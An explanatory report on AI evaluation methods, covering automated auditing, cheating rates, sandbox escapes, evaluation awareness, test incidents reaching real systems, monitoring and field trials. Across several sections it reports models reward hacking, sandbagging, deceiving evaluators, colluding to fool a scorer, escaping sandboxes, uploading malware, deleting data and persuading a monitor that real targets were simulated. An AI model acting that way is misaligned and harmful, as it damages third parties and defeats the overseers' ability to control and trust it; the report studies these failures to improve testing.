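Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand is slow, especially when each one requires a long conversation and realistic results from several tools. Anthropic has released two programs, Petri and Bloom, that use AI models to do most of this work.

An evaluator using Petri writes a short instruction, such as "See whether the model hides a mistake from its employer." An AI model called the auditor then writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results when the tested model uses a tool, such as the emails in an inbox. The auditor adapts to what the tested model does and can go back to try a different approach. A separate model, the judge, scores the finished transcript for many kinds of misconduct.

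Bloom estimates how often a model shows a particular behaviour. Given a description of the behaviour, it works out what the description covers, writes many scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, runs them on the tested model and grades the transcripts. The shop could use Petri to look for misconduct it hadn't thought of, and Bloom to measure how often its chatbot exceeds the refund limit.

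Anthropic tests its models with a more complex internal version of Petri before releasing them. The company cautions that the rates of bad behaviour it finds are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor tries to bring out such behaviour. The exact ranking of models can also depend on how the auditor works.

Automated grading adds another uncertainty. Anthropic could not check every grade by hand, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions, so much of its error cancels out. This works best when the same model is tested on two versions of a scenario. The errors may not cancel when different models are compared, as with the judges that misgraded Claude 2.1's safe answers.

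### Ability, tendency and opportunity

For a model to cause harm through its own conduct, it needs the ability to do so, a tendency to try and an opportunity. A rough estimate multiplies the three:

harmful acts = opportunities × chance of trying × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose the shop's payment tool now blocks refunds above $100, but a chatbot could get around the block by splitting a refund into several payments. Twenty conversations a day give it a reason to do this. Model A would try in only 0.1% of these conversations but succeed in 90% of its attempts, causing about one violation every 56 days. Model B would try in 10% of them and succeed in 30% of its attempts, causing about four violations a week. A capability test would rank Model A as more dangerous, although Model B would break the rule about 33 times as often.

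METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered similar factors in a pilot study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's permission. According to a summary by URIBurner, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust.

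Multiplying the factors is a simplification because they affect one another. A more capable model may notice opportunities that a weaker one would miss. It may also do more damage each time, which the formula leaves out.

A tendency to cheat can also distort a capability score. When given no warning, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the hacking tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. More than a third of the passes therefore didn't show the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

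### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards disabled, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The simulated scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user (Techzine, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, 2025).

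Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. In Anthropic's tests, o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 in most areas. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and some gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic already uses these tests to find and correct faults in its own models, which might give them an advantage, so o3's result is more persuasive.

The exercise also measured scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developer or user would not accept. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that scheming rates averaged below 25%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had both the highest and the lowest rates. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to deceive, while others underperformed on purpose or gave misleading explanations.

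The companies made the scenarios extreme on purpose, so these rates do not predict everyday behaviour. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it mainly wanted to understand the models' propensities for harmful action. To estimate risk from a scheming rate, a shop would need to know how often its own customers create similar pressures.

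### How often agents cheat

By December 2026, Gray Swan had tested 20 newer models for reward hacking, its term for cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

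| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. A company might be able to keep the first model away from the task where it cheats, but this wouldn't work for the second model. A buyer should therefore look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes.

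The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly due to chance. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large for chance to explain.

Other cheating tests give different rates because they use different definitions of cheating and different ways of provoking it. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if a model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is outside the task's scope or against the rules. Its hacking tests included 475 runs per model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. Comparing these rates with Gray Swan's would not show whether newer models cheat less.

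In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that minor cheating is a warning about how a model may behave in more important settings. Some evidence supports this. According to Faisal, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. The Opus 4.8 variant that attacked the simulated Hugging Face is an example.

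The real attack on Hugging Face, in July 2026, also began with a test, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, while working on a hacking benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

A low cheating rate is still weak evidence about a model's other faults. Google's Gemini models cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in outside material. If the shop's chatbot will read suppliers' emails, that resistance could matter more than the cheating rate.

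### Sandbox escapes

In the same assessment as the simulated Hugging Face attack, Anthropic gave its models programming tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

The fall from 59% to zero is large enough to suggest a real change in behaviour under these conditions. Anthropic has not confirmed the cause, but it believes that removing training tasks that models could complete by cheating has helped. Another possible explanation is that newer models behave better when they recognise a test.

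### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

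A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem for risk assessment only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model recognises 90% of scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in them. If it misbehaves in 3% of all scenarios, it must misbehave in 30% of those it does not recognise. If recognition made no difference, it would misbehave in 3% of each group.

The effect could also go the other way. A model might break a rule in a test because it treats the scenario as fictional, but behave better when there are signs that people could get hurt. The test would then overstate the risk.

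In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it detects a test. Anthropic has published one related measure. An AI investigator examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model's recognition of a test had influenced a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

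As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An assessor needs to know both before deciding how far to adjust a test result.

A model can also recognise a test but misjudge its purpose. Forkast reports that in an Apollo Research test for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about what the test measured.

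### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had entered real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The incidents provided rare evidence of how models behave when they are falsely told that nothing is real.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs.

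In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies scanning new uploads for threats.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's, downloading users' data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into another party's system but stopped when it recognised that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

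Anthropic first explained in July 2026 that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It revised this explanation in September, and now thinks the models also tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue (biased reasoning) and to pursue the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

Several experiments support the revision. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident one at a time, without the earlier context, the model classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly done so in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

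Anthropic also added evidence that the internet connection was real and restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. With this evidence, the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But the model still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the program by its original route.

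Opus 4.7 responded to different information. Anthropic restarted it at several points in its attack and added one item each time.

| Added information | Runs in which it still acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record for a business that was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that forbade access | 23% |
| A message from the operator that forbade access | 0% |

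Evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already described it as real. This kind of experiment is more useful to a deployer than a single rate because it suggests a remedy, namely stating clearly which systems an agent may use.

The timing of such a statement matters too. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it received, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the end.

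The UK AISI incident covered earlier in this report is a second case. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test as a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people.

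Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model calls the situation fake in its reasoning. This is a sensible default because a model that does harm whenever it labels its surroundings a simulation is dangerous if it applies the label wrongly, as Mythos 5 did.

### Whether the tests could have predicted the incidents

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 had faults this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. The one weak signal came from comparing two versions of the model, only one of which was trained with exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, though the difference was within the normal variation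 between training runs. Anthropic's employees found that version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

Anthropic used its automated auditor to recreate the conditions of the incidents and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

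In the newer models, this happened only in runs where the model had described the environment as simulated, which it was. This could mean that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would behave well in a real system, or that they would find reasons to call a real system fake, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the tests.

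Rankings also changed with the scenario. In the sandbox tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to escape. In the recreated hacking exercise, Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 27% of runs. If a developer had run only one of these tests, its impression of Sonnet 4.6 would have depended heavily on which one it ran.

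The tests did identify Mythos 5 as unusually reckless once Anthropic knew which conditions to recreate. Predicting a failure is harder because evaluators have to think of the conditions first. Even if a later test closely matches an incident, the same method might not find the next problem.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use alignment evaluations in broader arguments about whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, in part because Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the faults it knows about would cause little expected harm. Based partly on its alignment evaluations, Anthropic also thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe unknown fault that affects most of their behaviour. It expects safeguards to prevent much of the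 remaining harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

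The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

A risk assessment that relies on a model's limited ability has to be repeated as models improve. If a model has a harmful tendency but can't yet act on it effectively, the next model could be dangerous even if its tendency is no stronger. Anthropic acknowledges in the risk report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

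A model may do well on alignment tests without being safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on the tests. An evaluator could get some evidence by comparing the model's results on published tests with its results on new scenarios that the developer has never seen. A model that had only learned the tests should do noticeably worse on the new scenarios.

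### Making test results more predictive

Evaluators can respond to evaluation awareness by making scenarios more realistic. Tool results and data should be consistent, because a wrong date or an empty inbox can reveal that the scenario is a test. Anthropic also plans to add impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs with thousands of turns. The real incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a short conversation would have missed much of what happened.

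However, there is a limit to how realistic a test can safely be. The surest way to make the internet look real to a model is to connect the model to it, but doing so allowed UK AISI's test to affect real people. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

Evaluators can also build tests from real conversations. The shop could take old chats, remove personal details and let a new version of the chatbot reply from the point where the old one made a decision. The customers' messages up to that point would be realistic because real customers wrote them. But the shop would still have to simulate what happens next, since nobody knows how those customers would have reacted to a different reply.

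Anthropic did something similar with its incident transcripts. It had newer models continue the transcripts from just before the harmful decisions and measured how often they declined to go ahead on the next turn.

| Recorded incident | Claude Opus 5 declined | Claude Mythos 5.1 declined |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the malicious program | 100% | about 85% |
| Research model and the outside systems | near 0% | about 75% |
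| Opus 4.7 and the real company | just under 50% | about 82% |

Opus 5 was the safer model in the first case but much less safe in the second, so a set of real transcripts needs to include a variety of cases. Anthropic adds that the newer models were continuing another model's work, which they might not have started themselves.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognises a test without mentioning it. Some tools translate this activity into short written explanations. With Mythos 5, they gave weak evidence that the model's claims about the simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But these tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic still puts more trust in written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions. A more direct experiment would be to suppress the activity linked to test recognition and see whether behaviour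 changes. This could supply the estimate that cheema found missing.

Since no test can cover every situation, developers also monitor models after release. Anthropic checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. A system that blocks dangerous actions in its programming product would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's explanation that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50%.

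Monitoring can also show whether an alignment evaluation was realistic. If the shop's chatbot breaks the refund rule in 2% of test arguments about large refunds but in 10% of real ones, according to payment records, the test scenarios have left out something that real customers do. The shop can read those conversations and turn them into new tests. This comparison isn't possible for a single catastrophic act before the harm occurs, so the method works only for failures that are frequent and small enough to learn from.

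## Testing a system in its intended use

Evaluators have to invent most of the situations in an alignment evaluation and can easily leave out something that matters once a product has real users. A use-case evaluation starts with those users and tests the whole system in its intended use.

### Designing the test

The shop would first describe who will use its chatbot and what they will want. Most customers ask about deliveries, returns or faulty goods. Some write in a second language or type half a question on a phone. The description should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a customer falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived. Singapore AISI suggests asking what could go wrong with each of the system's features, which of those failures the safeguards don't cover, and what would happen if a safeguard failed.

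Deployers answer these questions very differently. The AI Verify Foundation gives examples from its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 deployers with specialist testers. A company that provides chatbots for public services in Malaysia worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. A recruitment firm worried about unfair bias, and a scam-checking service worried that fraudsters would trick it into labelling their messages as genuine.

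Testers then need a safe copy of the whole system. The shop's copy would have a dummy payment tool that returns the same messages as the real one. The dummy should sometimes return an error or nothing at all, because real tools fail. If the payment fails and the chatbot still tells the customer that the money is on its way, testers will find the mistake only by checking the payment record.

Testing the stages inside a system also helps. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. Its tester in the pilot first compared the final output with an expert's answer. The tester then checked separately whether the application had extracted the right facts, and worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the developers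 know to examine the step that turns facts into a recommendation. The shop could similarly check whether its chatbot retrieved the right policy before checking what it told the customer.

### Choosing cases and pass levels

Finding good test cases was the most common difficulty in the pilot, reported by 13 of the 17 projects. The hospital had old patient records, but people had to annotate them before a program could use them for testing. Other testers made their own cases. One had a language model write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot. Another took 100 typical queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and errors. Questions written from a source document have the same weakness as the shop's help-page test, because the document always contains the answer.

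Old customer conversations are a better source for the shop, but a random sample will contain few emergencies. If one conversation in 5,000 is about a heater that has started to smoke, a sample of 500 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including one. As with transcripts, the shop should add some emergencies on purpose and leave those out of the overall failure rate.

The shop also has to decide how well the chatbot must do. Singapore AISI recommends identifying failures that would be unacceptable however good the system is overall. If testers find one, the developers must fix it and the testers must try again. Where nobody can name an acceptable rate, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same work or with similar products. The shop's plan might look like this:

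| Type of case | Example | Pass level |
|---|---|---|
| Typical request | A customer asks how to return a lamp | No more wrong answers than employees give |
| Difficult request | A customer confuses two orders and leaves out the dates | No more wrong answers than the current chatbot gives |
| Foreseeable misuse | A customer invents a promise of a refund | No unauthorised refund above $100 |
| Rare emergency | A customer reports a smoking heater | Correct safety advice and an alert to an employee every time |

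People who know the work should help set these levels, because a general-purpose metric can miss what matters most. A standard score for a medical summary may give every fact equal weight, but the AI Verify Foundation points out that one wrong fact, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, can make the whole summary unusable. The shop should fix its pass levels before anyone sees the results, for the same reason that red-teamers define a violation in advance. It should also measure how many of the refused requests the system should have answered, as Changi Airport did for its chatbot.

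Most testers in the pilot used only a few hundred cases. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, which for the shop could still mean ten wrong answers a day.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

A test can include every part of a system and still leave out its user. In a trial with 1,298 people in Britain, researchers at Oxford measured how much difference the user makes. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

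In a trial, participants who used a language model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, which summarises the trial, adds that they were worse than the control group at identifying conditions, although the models had performed strongly on their own.

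The problems arose in the conversations between participants and the model. Bangor University (2026) explains that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and that its replies mixed good and poor recommendations, which made it hard for them to tell what to do.

The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better than someone reading about one, or might panic and describe it worse, so the exact percentages may not hold for patients. But the study gave the models the same scenarios with and without human users, so harder medical problems can't explain the gap. The shop should expect a similar gap. A chatbot that correctly answers "Can I return a kettle with a cracked lid after 20 days?" may do much worse with a customer who writes only "it's broken".

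Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Exploring patient trust* also describes an earlier trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. With so few physicians, that trial could have missed a modest improvement.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested an AI assistant called AI Consult with real patients. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal warns of a possibly serious error. The clinician has to acknowledge the warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

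*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic would get it. Physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant.

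Fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model runs the assistant, funded the study, helped write it and selected the physicians.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the others.

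The raw rates are slightly misleading because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the assistant's effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The assistant may have helped a little or not at all, but a large benefit is unlikely.

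The assistant did improve clinicians' notes, raising the odds that they recorded an appropriate diagnosis by 74%. If the trial had measured only the quality of the notes, Penda could reasonably have announced a clear success.

Clinicians also often disregarded the assistant's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. A benchmark of the assistant's advice would have measured its quality well, but not how rarely clinicians followed it fully.

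### Novices in a biology laboratory

An uplift trial can test whether a model would help someone cause harm. In one threat model for biological weapons, a person with no laboratory training uses a chatbot to learn how to produce a virus. Benchmark results made this look plausible by 2025, when the leading models were outperforming experts on questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology.

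*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

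The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of those with models and 12% of those without would complete all three. Only four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so.

The models may still have helped, despite these numbers. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. In a statistical analysis that combined the tasks, a person with a language model was estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

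The gap between the benchmarks and the trial probably exists partly because experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, for instance. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

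An assessor could misuse the trial to overstate or understate the risk. A real attacker would face a harder job in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and simplified some tasks. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, more skill with language models and a much better model than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. As of December 2026, the trial is mainly useful as evidence that benchmark scores and practical help can differ widely, and that each new generation of models needs to be tested separately.

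### AI tutors in different schools

Trials of AI tutors show how much the result can depend on the setting. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. In some classes, teachers built half of their mathematics lessons around Google's tutor for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

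*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied a different tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 schools in Tennessee. It estimated a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what students get from the same practice software without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. Students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations.

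The products, students and exams all differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the tutors. They do suggest that a tutor helps more when teachers build lessons around it than when schools only provide access. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more, and the trial's estimates imply that a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. A school for struggling students should therefore expect a smaller gain than the trial's overall figure.

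### Cost, delay and other drawbacks

Many of the tests in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. Trials take far more time and money. The 153 novices spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the researchers paid them by the hour. Few companies could justify such a trial for a shop's chatbot. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators with little money begin with a small set of cases, which can reveal early problems and show where more testing would be worthwhile.

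Trials also lag behind the technology. Penda's trial used GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the results appeared. Google dealt with this by updating the tutor during its trial in Sierra Leone, where students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The result reflects what a school would have experienced, but the effects of the two versions can't be separated. *StudentBench* (2026), a continuing comparison of human and AI tutors, adds new models as they become available and assigns students to them at random, so a new model can be tested without designing a new trial.

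Rare harms are harder to measure. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events during the trial to the Penda assistant. But with about 4,700 patients in the AI group, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly one serious harm in 1,560 patients, even if patients are treated as independent. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so the trial can't rule out a serious harm every day or two. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

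Assessors can learn more from a small trial by also counting errors that could lead to serious harm, such as the 4% of red-warning advice that experts judged unsafe or inappropriate. These errors are common enough to measure, and red-teamers can look for the conditions under which one would cause an injury.

Ethical concerns limit what a trial can include. The Oxford researchers used invented scenarios, so no one's health depended on the advice. Hong and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, gave participants safety training and consulted security experts before publishing. The Penda trial sensibly left out patients who needed emergency treatment, so it provides no evidence about emergencies, where bad advice could do the most damage.

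Results may also not hold in other clinics. Penda's clinics are private and mostly urban, and they already audited their clinicians' work. Clinics with weaker checks might benefit more from the assistant, or might be slower to notice its mistakes. In the earlier of the two Penda studies, managers also coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues in acting on red warnings, whereas the later trial added no incentives. Before relying on either result, a clinic should check which of these conditions it shares and run a small test of its own.

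### Simulated users

Evaluators can avoid some of these drawbacks by having a language model play the user, as Anthropic's automated auditors do. At Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with staff to describe various kinds of traveller, then generated many prompts that they might send. Nobody can be harmed in a simulation, and testers can repeat it with every new version of the system.

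Evaluators can easily underestimate how many prompts they need to catch a rare failure. If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence.

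Running more prompts doesn't help if simulated users don't behave like real ones. The pilot doesn't show how closely they match, because its organisers did not ask to see the test results. The trials with real people give reasons for caution. A model that has read a medical scenario can easily mention every symptom in it, but many of the Oxford participants didn't know what to mention. Students in Tennessee mostly sent the tutor bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts, so a simulated student who asks thoughtful questions would test the tutor on conversations that rarely happen.

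Singapore AISI recommends comparing generated test data with real user logs. The shop could take 500 old conversations, give simulated customers the same problems, and compare how often real and simulated customers leave out an order number or give up. It should also compare how often the same version of the chatbot fails with each group. Until it has made these comparisons, the shop can use simulated customers to find failures but shouldn't use them to estimate how common they are.

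### Staged release

A developer can also limit the harm by introducing a system gradually. The safest stage is shadow mode, in which the system works on real cases but its output isn't used. The shop's chatbot could draft a reply to every customer while employees continued to write the real ones, and the shop could compare the two. This tests the chatbot on real questions at little risk, but it can't show how customers would respond to its answers.

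Penda used shadow mode for the clinicians who did not have the assistant, to see which warnings they would have received. After the first month, clinicians with the assistant were leaving only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than clinicians who had never seen the warnings. Penda responded with the coaching, and the number of unresolved warnings fell substantially.

Observers in the clinics found another fault that pre-release tests had missed. When many clinicians used the assistant at once, its advice arrived too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds. A tester working alone is unlikely to find this kind of fault.

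Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. Suppose the shop lets its chatbot answer 5% of customers, or 50 a day, for 30 days. If none of the 1,500 answers contains a false refund rule, the upper bound on the rate of false answers is 0.2%, or up to two a day once the chatbot serves everyone. The true rate of misuse could be higher than this stage shows, because fraudsters may not bother with the chatbot until most customers have access to it.

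Testing has to continue after the full release, since a new model, a changed policy or a different mix of customers can alter the results. Singapore AISI recommends using the original evaluation to prepare for this. The shop can add the evaluation's test cases to its permanent set of tests, alongside the successful attacks, and use the findings to help decide how often to reassess the system and what should trigger an urgent review. For example, it could decide in advance to switch off the payment tool after two unauthorised refunds in a week and keep it off until someone has read the conversations.

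## Explaining what each metric means for a deployment

When the shop is ready to release its chatbot, it may have a benchmark score, an attack success rate, a cheating rate and the results of a small trial. The manager who must approve the release may not know what these results mean for customers. An evaluator can help by writing a short relevance statement for each metric that explains why it bears on a given risk in a given deployment setting, and where the link is weak.

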